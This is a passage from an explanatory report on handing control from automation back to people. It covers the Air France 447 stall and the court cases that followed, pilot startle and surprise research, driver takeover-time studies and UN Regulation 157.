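The captain had left for his rest break eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was the flying pilot. The other copilot, who was 37 and had 6,547 hours, was monitoring.

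| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Switches to alternate law and rolls 8 degrees to the right | Flying pilot takes control, steers left and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 to 0:08 | Stall warning sounds twice, for a second or less each time | Monitoring pilot asks what it is |
| 0:11 | Nose is rising to 11 degrees, which takes about 10 seconds | Monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
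| About 0:20 | Climbs at 6,000 feet a minute | Monitoring pilot reads out fault messages, then notices the climb and asks the flying pilot to descend |
| 0:31 | Left-hand speed reading recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 below cruising speed | Flying pilot has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 0:46 | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | Flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up; monitoring pilot is calling the captain |
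| About 1:00 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots; aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet | Flying pilot keeps pulling |
| 1:32 | Falling | Monitoring pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost at once |
| About 1:40 | Falls through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute; speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | Captain has just returned |
| About 2:15 | Speeds become valid again and the stall warning restarts | Flying pilot lowers the nose |
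| About 3:40 | Near 10,000 feet | Both copilots move their sidesticks at the same time |
| 4:12 | Ground-proximity warnings sound | |
| 4:23 | Hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up, falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute | |

The climb caused the stall. An airliner can climb that fast at high altitude only by trading speed for height, and a slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack to stay up. The engines were also producing too little power for level flight. The automatic thrust had been slightly slowing the aircraft before the turbulence, and after it disconnected, the engines stayed at that low setting until the flying pilot adjusted them.

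After the 54-second stall warning began, the aircraft's automatic trim followed the flying pilot's inputs and tilted the tail's stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until impact. Even full thrust could not accelerate the aircraft against the drag from such a high angle of attack. The crew could have recovered only by pushing the nose down, and they would have had to push harder the longer they waited.

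The BEA also simulated about the first 50 seconds without any inputs from the flying pilot. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude barely changed, so doing nothing would have been safer, at least for a while.

The report sets no deadline for recovery. The stall warning gave a clear cue 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA thought that by about two minutes only a very determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. This suggests the crew had between one and two minutes to act, far longer than the few seconds the Uber operator had. The two copilots were also awake and paying attention, but they lacked an accurate picture of what was happening and practice in dealing with it.

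### What the pilots could see and hear

No message in the cockpit identified the fault. The central display listed its consequences, including the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the protections of normal law. The computers had changed control law because of a check Airbus had included to detect icing of several pitot tubes, but the display did not show this reason. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast.

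The false drop in speed also made the flying pilot's display show an altitude loss of about 330 feet, because the aircraft corrects its altitude reading for speed. His first pull on the stick may have been partly an attempt to regain this height, which the aircraft had not lost.

The flight director's steering guidance disappeared and came back several times. When it returned, its target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later one of 1,400, instead of the cruising altitude. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably followed the guidance without noticing the change. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight director off for this reason, but neither copilot called for it. Crews who had the same fault on other flights rarely used the procedure either.

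An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, so the pilots were already used to noise. The first two stall warnings were very short because the frozen tubes made all three speeds read falsely low. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the measured speed, and the low readings raised it.

Later, the stall warning stopped when the aircraft was deepest in the stall. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings and silence the warning. Airbus designed the system this way to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need a certain airflow to work. But as the A330 fell with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, its measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning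 came back. It restarted ten times before impact.

This is a serious design flaw, but it can't explain how the aircraft stalled, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It does help explain why the captain didn't recognise the stall. He returned to the cockpit about when the warning stopped, and the aircraft was still close to the altitude at which he had left it.

### What their training had covered

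Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise was set just after take-off, at low altitude, and produced no fault messages. Air France pilots told the BEA that it surprised them little or not at all, because they knew it was coming.

The pilots had learned about stalls in basic flying lessons and in one or two low-altitude simulator sessions on the smaller A320. Air France did not repeat the stall exercise in its regular refresher training. The stall procedure for take-off called for full thrust and a pitch of about 12.5 degrees. The flying pilot applied full thrust and held the nose close to that angle, so he may have been following the take-off procedure from memory. At 38,000 feet, the engines did not have enough power for it to work.

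Better simulators would have only partly helped. Their makers had no flight-test data for an aircraft in a full stall, so crews could practise only the approach to a stall. But crews could have practised gentle hand-flying at high altitude and seen how small the margin before a stall was.

According to Airbus's training manual, the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. That made some sense as long as the protections worked, but it left pilots unprepared for a fault that removed the protections and gave them manual control at the same moment. Bainbridge had described a very similar situation in 1983. Airbus had begun to address the gap at a training conference in December 2008, where it discussed frozen pitot tubes as a possible cause of stalls and the need for pilots to make measured inputs when startled.

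### Startle, then confusion

The BEA attributed the size of the flying pilot's first inputs mainly to startle and emotional shock. Startle is a brief, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, in this case the autopilot's disconnection alarm. The pilot had been uneasy about the weather ahead for over half an hour and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud. The BEA thought this anxiety, the unfamiliar control law and his lack of practice at high altitude made his reaction worse.

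Startle is a weaker explanation for what he did next, because a reflex lasts seconds and he kept the aircraft climbing for most of a minute. The BEA acknowledged this and suggested that he may also have been concentrating on the roll, overloaded by trying to understand the fault, or half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted earlier. He never said what he was trying to do, so the recordings don't show which explanation is right.

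Surprise, the recognition that events do not match one's expectations, can last until somebody explains the events, and here nobody did. About 50 seconds after the long stall warning began, the flying pilot said he had the impression that they were going fast, then reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. His impression could have come from the noisy airflow and from the stalling wing, which was shaking the aircraft in a way that pilots often associate with excessive speed. The display had also shown the aircraft accelerating, because the reading from his frozen tube rose suddenly when the tube cleared. He may have believed, as many Airbus pilots did, that the aircraft could not stall.

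The monitoring pilot had noticed the climb, but he asked only for a descent, without giving a target pitch angle or altitude. When the nose came down a little, he probably assumed the problem was under control and went back to diagnosing the fault. He then switched the flying pilot's display to another speed source just as the original one was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall.

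### Pilots, cockpit or training?

The BEA asked whether another crew would have done the same in that situation. It thought any crew would have been surprised, and it did not consider the failure to use the airspeed procedure to be specific to these pilots. But it could not fully explain the long climb, and that is the best evidence for emphasizing this crew's role.

One argument blames the crew's airmanship, since pilots learn in their first lessons to lower the nose when an aircraft is about to stall. Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the accident are things the crew did or failed to do. Their teamwork was also poor. The captain left the cockpit without clearly telling the two copilots who was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one, but after the disconnection the more experienced copilot gradually took the lead without either of them saying so. Air France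 gave copilots no specific training in standing in for a captain.

The cockpit's design made these errors harder to catch. One pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving a sidestick, especially at night, so the monitoring pilot had to infer from the instruments that the other was pulling back. The aircraft did not display its angle of attack, the one measurement that would have shown the stall directly. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot also has to pull harder as the speed falls, and can feel that something is wrong. The A330 in alternate law did not give this cue. Certification authorities had accepted its absence because normal law protected the aircraft from stalling, but this reasoning does not hold once that protection is gone.

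Training and regulation seem the most important of the three, because they determined how prepared any crew would be. In their safety case, the authorities assumed that pilots would recognise an approaching stall and remember what to do, even though pilots almost never encountered one. Nobody had checked whether they could do this at high altitude after an unexpected failure. The BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, airline oversight and the search for the wreckage.

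The fault itself might also have been prevented. In 2007, after reports of inconsistent airspeed readings in heavy rain and ice, Airbus issued a bulletin recommending that one model of pitot tube on the A330 be replaced with a newer one. It revised the bulletin in 2008 and dropped the claim that the newer model was better in icing. In February 2009 Thales, which made the tubes, tested both models and found that the newer one coped better with ice, although no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition in a real cloud.

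### The criminal case

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with manslaughter. According to the Associated Press' *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of not training its crews for pitot icing despite knowing the risk, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or make sure that pilots had the training.

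A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. It found that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash* quoted the judge as saying that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient". Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed the acquittal.

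The appeal trial ran from September to December 2025. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, as CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reported. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. The Standard reported that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

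The two courts differed over how certain the link between the companies' failings and the pilots' actions had to be. A crew who had practised losing their airspeed readings at high altitude would probably have held the nose steady, but nobody can prove that these two pilots would have. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings if it refers to causes, because the flying pilot's inputs clearly helped cause the stall. It is easier to defend as a judgement about who should answer for sending up a crew unprepared for a known fault. Both companies said they would appeal, which could prolong the case for years.

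## What do startle and surprise do to a crew?

Startle may account for the Air France pilot's first inputs, but surprise may explain more of what followed. The two have different triggers and do different kinds of harm, though pilots and researchers have often used the words interchangeably because one event can cause both.

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes startle as a reflex that typically comes within a tenth of a second of a sudden, intense stimulus. People blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows. If the threat continues, they breathe faster and their heart rate rises. Richard Thackray, who studied startle for the FAA, concluded in 1988 that people could have trouble processing information for 17 to 60 seconds after being startled.

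Surprise begins with a failed expectation and needs neither a loud noise nor a threat.

| | Startle | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sudden, intense stimulus that might be dangerous | An event that doesn't match what the person expected |
| Duration | The reflex is very brief, but the stress after it can last a minute or more | Until the person finds an explanation |
| Effect | Involuntary movement, then slower thinking | Effort spent on working out what is happening, or action based on a wrong explanation |
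| Example | Lightning strikes during a forecast thunderstorm | A flight display goes blank in calm weather |

### When an explanation stops working

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines earlier research on startle and surprise into one model. In the model, people understand a situation through a "frame", which is like a mental model but also covers what is happening now and what ought to happen next. A pilot with the right frame knows where to look and can respond almost automatically.

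Surprise comes when the pilot notices something that doesn't fit their frame, or current explanation of the situation. Small signs are easy to miss when they point to something the pilot considers unlikely. To account for a mismatch, the pilot may decide that they misread an instrument, or may add a detail to the explanation. If neither works, they have to drop the explanation and find a new one, which takes the most effort and which people tend to avoid. Until they find one, they can only react to each cue as it comes.

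Stress makes this search harder. It draws attention to whatever looks most threatening and leaves less working memory for comparing readings, so people fall back on simple, familiar solutions. The stress increases when they are startled or realize that they don't understand what is going on.

Landman's doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), applied the model to the 2004 crash of Flash Airlines flight 604. The captain had started a long left turn, but the aircraft rolled to the right, too slowly for him to feel it. When the first officer told him they were turning right, he asked, "How turning right?" He then seemed to accept it, but steered further right. Landman argues that he was still reading his instruments as if the aircraft were banked to the left. At least one investigating party did not rule out other causes.

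A model is easy to fit to an accident afterwards, so Landman also tested part of it. She misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banked, then asked them to level it using the instruments. The false expectation led some of them to steer the wrong way, too quickly for the error to have come from feeling overwhelmed. This supports the idea that a wrong explanation can cause errors even without much stress.

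### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from routine training, including a stall and a wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). Each pilot faced the events both as practised in training and without warning. Their responses were appropriate and similar when the events were familiar, but less appropriate and far more varied when they were unexpected. Landman notes that some pilots responded exceptionally late and that they had difficulty recognising the unexpected wind shear.

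Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, measured the effect more precisely. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in a simulator, then faced the same stall twice. Before one, the researchers told them it was coming. Before the other, they said the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement, and just as the stall began, they asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

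When they expected the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down, but only six did so when it surprised them. The others either began with a different control or rolled the aircraft or used the rudder hard at about the same time as they pushed the nose down. For each of the other three steps the researchers checked, five or six fewer pilots completed it correctly when surprised. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but part of that increase came from making the pilots look away from their instruments.

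These pilots had practised the procedure only minutes earlier, so they can't have forgotten it through lack of use. They also reported no reliable increase in anxiety, which suggests that surprise can disrupt a response even when the pilot isn't very frightened. For the same reason, the experiment is a weak test of the model's claim that stress makes it harder to find a new explanation. The harm was limited, since every pilot recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 when not. Many pilots missed steps even when they knew what was coming, and more thorough training might have made them less vulnerable to surprise.

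Other researchers have studied sudden threats. *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events* (Martin, Murray and Bates) describes a simulator experiment from June 2012 in which 18 pilots qualified on the aircraft type each flew two instrument approaches. They had to abandon the landing and climb away, and on one approach they unexpectedly heard a fire alarm and a loud explosion. The noise didn't change what they had to do, but Landman reports that a third of them started the climb late. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin, Murray and colleagues, 2016) explains that startle causes more stress when someone already feels threatened. That fits the BEA's view that the Air France pilot's worry about the weather made his reaction worse.

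Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They put 26 professional pilots through eight short flights, six of which included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. They answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point scale of how startled they felt. Surprise had no reliable effect of its own.

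Startle had a small effect. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds (calculated from the figure per point). An engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for how startled and surprised the pilots were. The slowing passed quickly after the lightning strike but lasted all 28 seconds of the test when pilots had to counter an unwanted movement of the aircraft. Flying a damaged aircraft therefore seems to take up at least as much attention as being startled by the damage. In a 2025 laboratory experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, startle did no measurable harm, and people did slightly better afterwards when the task was mentally demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate when they have only one task and no sense of danger.

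Their result for surprise doesn't contradict the stall experiment, because the two studies measured different things. The clicking task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, but not whether they have understood the problem. Some of the surprises were also easy to explain. For example, a pilot whose main display goes blank can see that it has failed and look at the backup.

### How much can startle explain?

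After an accident, "startle" can become a name for any bad reaction. If investigators infer startle only from the crew's mistakes, they can apply the label to almost every crew that crashes, and no evidence could count against it.

Startle is a good explanation in some cases. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a BEA report on an Airbus A340 flying from Caracas to Paris. A gust set off an overspeed warning, and the monitoring pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the nose up for six seconds, moving his sidestick as far as three-quarters of the way back. He later said he didn't remember doing it. The BEA called this a reflex. The input fits startle because it was short, followed a sudden alarm and apparently wasn't deliberate.

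The startle reflex is too brief to explain errors that last for minutes. Stress can last longer, especially if the threat continues, as it did for the 737 MAX crews, who faced stall warnings and conflicting instruments. A false belief about what the aircraft is doing can explain why a pilot keeps making one particular mistake, which stress alone doesn't explain. While the pilot holds that belief, the wrong action seems sensible.

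Surprise, too, explains nothing if the error is the only evidence that the pilot misunderstood the situation. Investigators need independent evidence of what the crew believed, such as the flying pilot's remark on Air France 447 that they seemed to be going fast. The distinction between startle and surprise also affects what airlines and manufacturers should change. Teaching pilots to calm down may help with startle, but a calm pilot looking at a misleading display can still reach the wrong conclusion.

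### Practising for surprise

In its report on Air France 447, the BEA criticised airline training for using repetitive exercises that crews knew well. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, explains in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* that European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in training.

One way to prepare pilots for surprise is to make simulator exercises less predictable. Landman compared two groups of ten airline pilots who practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar aircraft. One group always knew what was about to fail and practised each failure repeatedly under the same conditions. The other group was told little beforehand and practised the failures in a mixed order, with different winds and timings. Both groups then had to land an aircraft that had lost most of the power in one engine and most of its rudder control.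 Pilots from the varied group were more likely to apply what they had practised, and more of them landed successfully.

During practice, the varied group took longer to identify the failures, so the method may look worse to an instructor who judges it by how smoothly sessions go. The varied group also did no better on an airspeed indicator failure, which neither group had practised. They had probably learned to understand uneven thrust more deeply, not to handle surprise in general. The tests came straight after practice, so they don't show how long the benefit would last.

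A study by Gillen, described by Flight Safety Foundation, also supports practice in diagnosing problems. In a high-altitude emergency, crews' success depended most on whether they identified the problem. Gillen concluded that targeted training could help crews through the period of impaired thinking after a startle, though the training wasn't meant to prevent the startle.

### Pausing before acting

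Airlines can't practise every possible failure, so some researchers have tried teaching pilots a short routine to use after any shock. One is called COOL, and PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020) gives its steps:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, relax the shoulders and notice what your hands are doing to the controls.
- Observe: scan the main flight readings without concentrating on the problem yet.
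- Outline: work out what doesn't make sense and what might be wrong.
- Lead: make a plan and act on it.

Landman tested the COOL routine with 24 pilots, half of whom learned it. In four startling scenarios, those who had learned it planned ahead better and decided earlier, but their immediate responses were worse. They tended to begin the routine too soon, while the aircraft still needed their attention. *Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 pilots, apparently the same ones, used the full routine 90% to 100% of the time and rated its usefulness 4 out of 5. But they struggled to put immediate threats first, even though the researchers had stressed that flying the aircraft took priority.

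A later routine, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", has that priority in its name. In *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, 13 airline pilots learned it and 12 did not. After sudden upsets, the trained pilots used it more often than other pilots had used COOL in the same scenarios. However, it had no significant effect on their flying performance, stress or mental effort. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it also provided no evidence that the new routine kept COOL's advantage in planning.

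Some airline pilots already use a similar routine, the Reset Method, at work. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 of them, who generally felt it reduced stress and prepared them better. Halldale's *First Look* reports that 39.2% had used it after a real event, and that 98.8% of those found it useful. These are pilots' opinions, and nobody compared their flying with that of pilots who didn't use it. The pilots who most needed the routine may have been too overwhelmed to remember it. Some said they skipped it because they felt an urge to act quickly, and others found it hard to fit into upsets and emergency landings.

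Pilots also need to practise a routine before they will use it. Landman studied one airline's method, in which pilots slowly turn their heads from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Very few used it in the simulator session that followed, and she suspected that they had received too little explanation and practice. *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* found that only 38% of 234 helicopter pilots had received specific training for startle and surprise, and 1% had learned a breathing technique.

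Whether a pause helps depends on what the aircraft will do in the meantime. Air France 447 would have roughly held its height for a while without the flying pilot's inputs, so he would have had time to take a breath and check his instruments. A pilot who stalls near the ground has to push the nose down before pausing.

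## How long does a person need to take over?

A driver may have only a few seconds to take over, as the Tempe operator did. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers in cars, mostly by asking drivers in a simulator to take control from a car that is driving itself. On average, drivers respond in under three seconds. But most of these studies measure only the time until the driver first steers or brakes, which can be well before the driver has steady control.

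### From the alert to steady control

| Stage | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the alert or the hazard | When the eyes first move |
| Look | Turns to the road | When the eyes reach the road |
| Move | Puts down a phone or book and returns hands and feet to the controls | When the hands touch the wheel |
| Understand | Works out where other vehicles are and what the problem is | Mirror checks, which are only a rough guide |
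| Decide | Chooses whether to brake, steer or do both | Very little directly |
| Act | Makes a first deliberate input | Often, a steering angle over 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% |
| Stabilise | Settles into normal control | Lane position and steering corrections |

These stages overlap, since a driver can have both hands on the wheel while still working out what is wrong and what to do. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) write in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that getting into position takes roughly the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is partly a reflex. The time needed to understand the situation probably varies much more, because a busy road takes longer to make sense of than an empty one.

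The last stage can take longer than all the others together. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation came back on.

In one experiment, drivers made few steering corrections for about the first 10 seconds after taking over. They then made far more, and the car wandered more within its lane. Their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. In another experiment, lane-keeping took up to 22 seconds to settle when drivers had been doing a mentally demanding task.

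Drivers may need less than 40 seconds' warning, because someone whose steering is still a little rough may be able to brake for an obstacle. Merat and colleagues had no fully manual drive for comparison, so they could tell when the steering stopped changing but not when it became as good as usual. But a driver who has to make a difficult manoeuvre five seconds after taking over will do so during the worst part of those 40 seconds.

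Drivers kept their eyes on the road more consistently when the automation switched off on a schedule. In the other drive, it switched off when they had been looking away, so it is hard to tell whether the difference arose because drivers expected the scheduled handover or because they were already paying attention.

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of first responses. It covers 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, and includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition tested. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

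These averages varied between test conditions with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That figure does not include the variation between individual drivers within each condition. Conditions with slower averages tended to have more variation between responses (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones even more.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of what causes the differences.

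| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |
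| Alert with sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.*

Urgency also had a large effect in their statistical model. For a driver doing a hands-free visual task, the model predicted an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds when the situation was highly urgent and 3.43 seconds when it was not very urgent. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

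In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers. They asked 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph in a simulator to take over once they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest takeovers took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds, respectively.

Part of that difference is the time it takes to put down the reading material. Drivers may also have finished a sentence or checked their mirrors before taking over. The long times show how long drivers may take when nothing tells them to hurry, but these drivers might have been able to respond faster.

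### Why a fast response doesn't justify a short warning

Drivers adjust how quickly they take over to the time they have. In an earlier review of 25 studies, Eriksson and Stanton found that average takeover times rose from 1.14 seconds with a three-second warning to 3.04 seconds with a seven-second one. Drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner because they had less time to look around first, not because they were better at taking over. An average of two seconds in an urgent test therefore doesn't show that a three-second warning leaves a comfortable margin.

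Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. A fast first input can therefore be a sign that the warning came too late. Similarly, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within three to four seconds, but reacting that quickly would help only if they did the right thing.

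Urgent tests also tend to leave out the slowest people. If a simulated car hits an obstacle five seconds after the alert, nobody can record a six-second takeover. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so they are not counted in the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the reported means too low.

Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment by Wu and others that shows how misleading the average takeover time can be. Drivers took over in an average of 2.07 seconds with a three-second warning and 3.08 seconds with a 15-second warning. Both averages were within the time allowed, but the researchers still recommended the 15-second warning.

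To avoid confusing the two times, Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the predicted takeover time and a buffer for what comes after it:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

In ten studies that recommended a time budget, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended buffer was another 6 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. Even this may be too short, because eight of 11 studies with recommendations recommended the longest warning they had tested, or a longer one. A study that tested only 4 and 7 seconds could show that 7 is better without showing that it is enough.

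Drivers may also ignore a request to take over that comes very early, treating it as a false alarm if nothing seems wrong. Liang and colleagues would like cars to predict how long each driver will need and time the warning accordingly. Cameras and steering sensors could help by detecting, for example, that a driver is looking down or has no hands on the wheel. But a car can't warn of a hazard before its sensors detect it. To give seven seconds' warning of a stationary car at 120 km/h, the sensors must recognise it from 233 metres away.

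### Median drivers and slow drivers

At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres every second. These are the distances it would cover before the driver's first response, using the times above:

| Takeover | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in Zhang and colleagues' review | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Median after monitoring, at the driver's own pace | 4.6 seconds | 143 metres |
| Median after reading, at the driver's own pace | 6.1 seconds | 190 metres |
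| Slowest after reading | 21.0 seconds | 657 metres |
| Slowest after monitoring | 25.8 seconds | 806 metres |

Suppose the car asks for help 300 metres before a closed lane. The median driver who is reading takes over with 110 metres left, or about 3.5 seconds at that speed. The slowest would take over more than 11 seconds after the car reached the closure. A designer who looked only at the median would conclude that 300 metres was enough.

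The slowest reader would probably have hurried on seeing a closed lane, so 657 metres is too pessimistic an estimate for an emergency. The comparison still shows that a designer needs to know how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer, and those few are the most likely to crash. To use invented figures, if 1% of drivers need more time than the warning gives them, a fleet with 10,000 takeovers a day would have 100 drivers a day running out of time. Reducing the average takeover time would not help them if the slowest drivers stayed as slow.

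The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reported that Eriksson and Stanton's team wanted designers to consider the full range of takeover times. But the slowest responses are very hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues warned that crashes may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. An experiment would need more than 100,000 takeovers to expect one response that extreme. A longer warning also won't help a driver who sleeps through it.

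### Simulators, volunteers and short sessions

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review used real cars. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, also noted that most research on drivers and automation had taken place in laboratories or on closed test tracks. Simulators are probably more reliable for comparisons, such as whether holding a phone slows people down, than for measuring exactly how many seconds a takeover takes. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know they can't be hurt, or more quickly because they pay more attention when researchers are watching.

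Reported takeover times from real roads are lower. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, that averaged 1.14 seconds. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road and be ready to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone could take over after reading or watching a film with the manufacturer's permission.

Volunteers in experiments also expect to take over, and most do it more than once in a session. Eriksson and Stanton asked their drivers to switch to or from manual control every 30 to 45 seconds. The owner of a reliable car might go months without a request and then get one during a phone call. Since a single earlier takeover makes people about a second faster, experiments probably underestimate how long that owner would need. Experiments also give drivers little time to build the trust that comes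 with weeks of use, and an unexpected alert can startle people in a way that a scheduled one doesn't. Few experiments include drivers who are drunk or very tired.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for cars that can drive themselves on motorways while the driver looks away. UNECE is the United Nations body that oversees vehicle standards. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

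When the car reaches a limit, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a fallback manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it can begin this manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

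Most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken over within the 10 seconds, and the car would have started to stop for the slowest ones. This makes the rule much safer than a 10-second warning after which the automation switches off. It still depends on the car being able to keep driving, and stopping on a motorway has its own dangers, as the BlueCruise crashes into stationary cars showed.

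The first version of UN Regulation 157 covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes a major revision, adopted in June 2022, that raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and the fallback manoeuvre. The revision took effect in January 2023. In May 2026, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, still gave Regulation 157 as the basis for approving these cars.

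A handover is much harder for the car at 130 km/h than at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 35 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres and needs another 163 metres to stop, a total of more than half a kilometre. The car has to request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching anything it knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway.

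The regulation also requires the car to switch off any film or game on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, as UNECE explains in the introduction to an amendment. The car can't stop the driver from reading a book or using a handheld phone, and handheld devices caused one of the longest delays in Zhang and colleagues' review. Whether drivers may use these devices depends on national traffic laws.

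If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car must also check that they are paying attention before it hands over control. It can do this by detecting whether they are looking at the road or the mirrors. These checks cover the first three stages of a takeover, but the car cannot directly check whether the driver understands the situation, and their steering may take another half a minute to settle.

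## Does automation hand back control in the situations people handle worst?

An automated car usually hands control back to its driver because it has reached a limit, such as the end of the motorway or a hazard it can't handle. Much other automation also does what it can and leaves the rest to a person. If machines tend to reach their limits where people also struggle, the cases people are given will be harder than average. This selection effect can make a safety plan fail even when the operator is as attentive and skilled as ever.

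### Why a 99% record can mislead

Suppose a person does a job by hand 10,000 times, with these invented results:

| Cases | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,800 | 9,780 | 99.8% |
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

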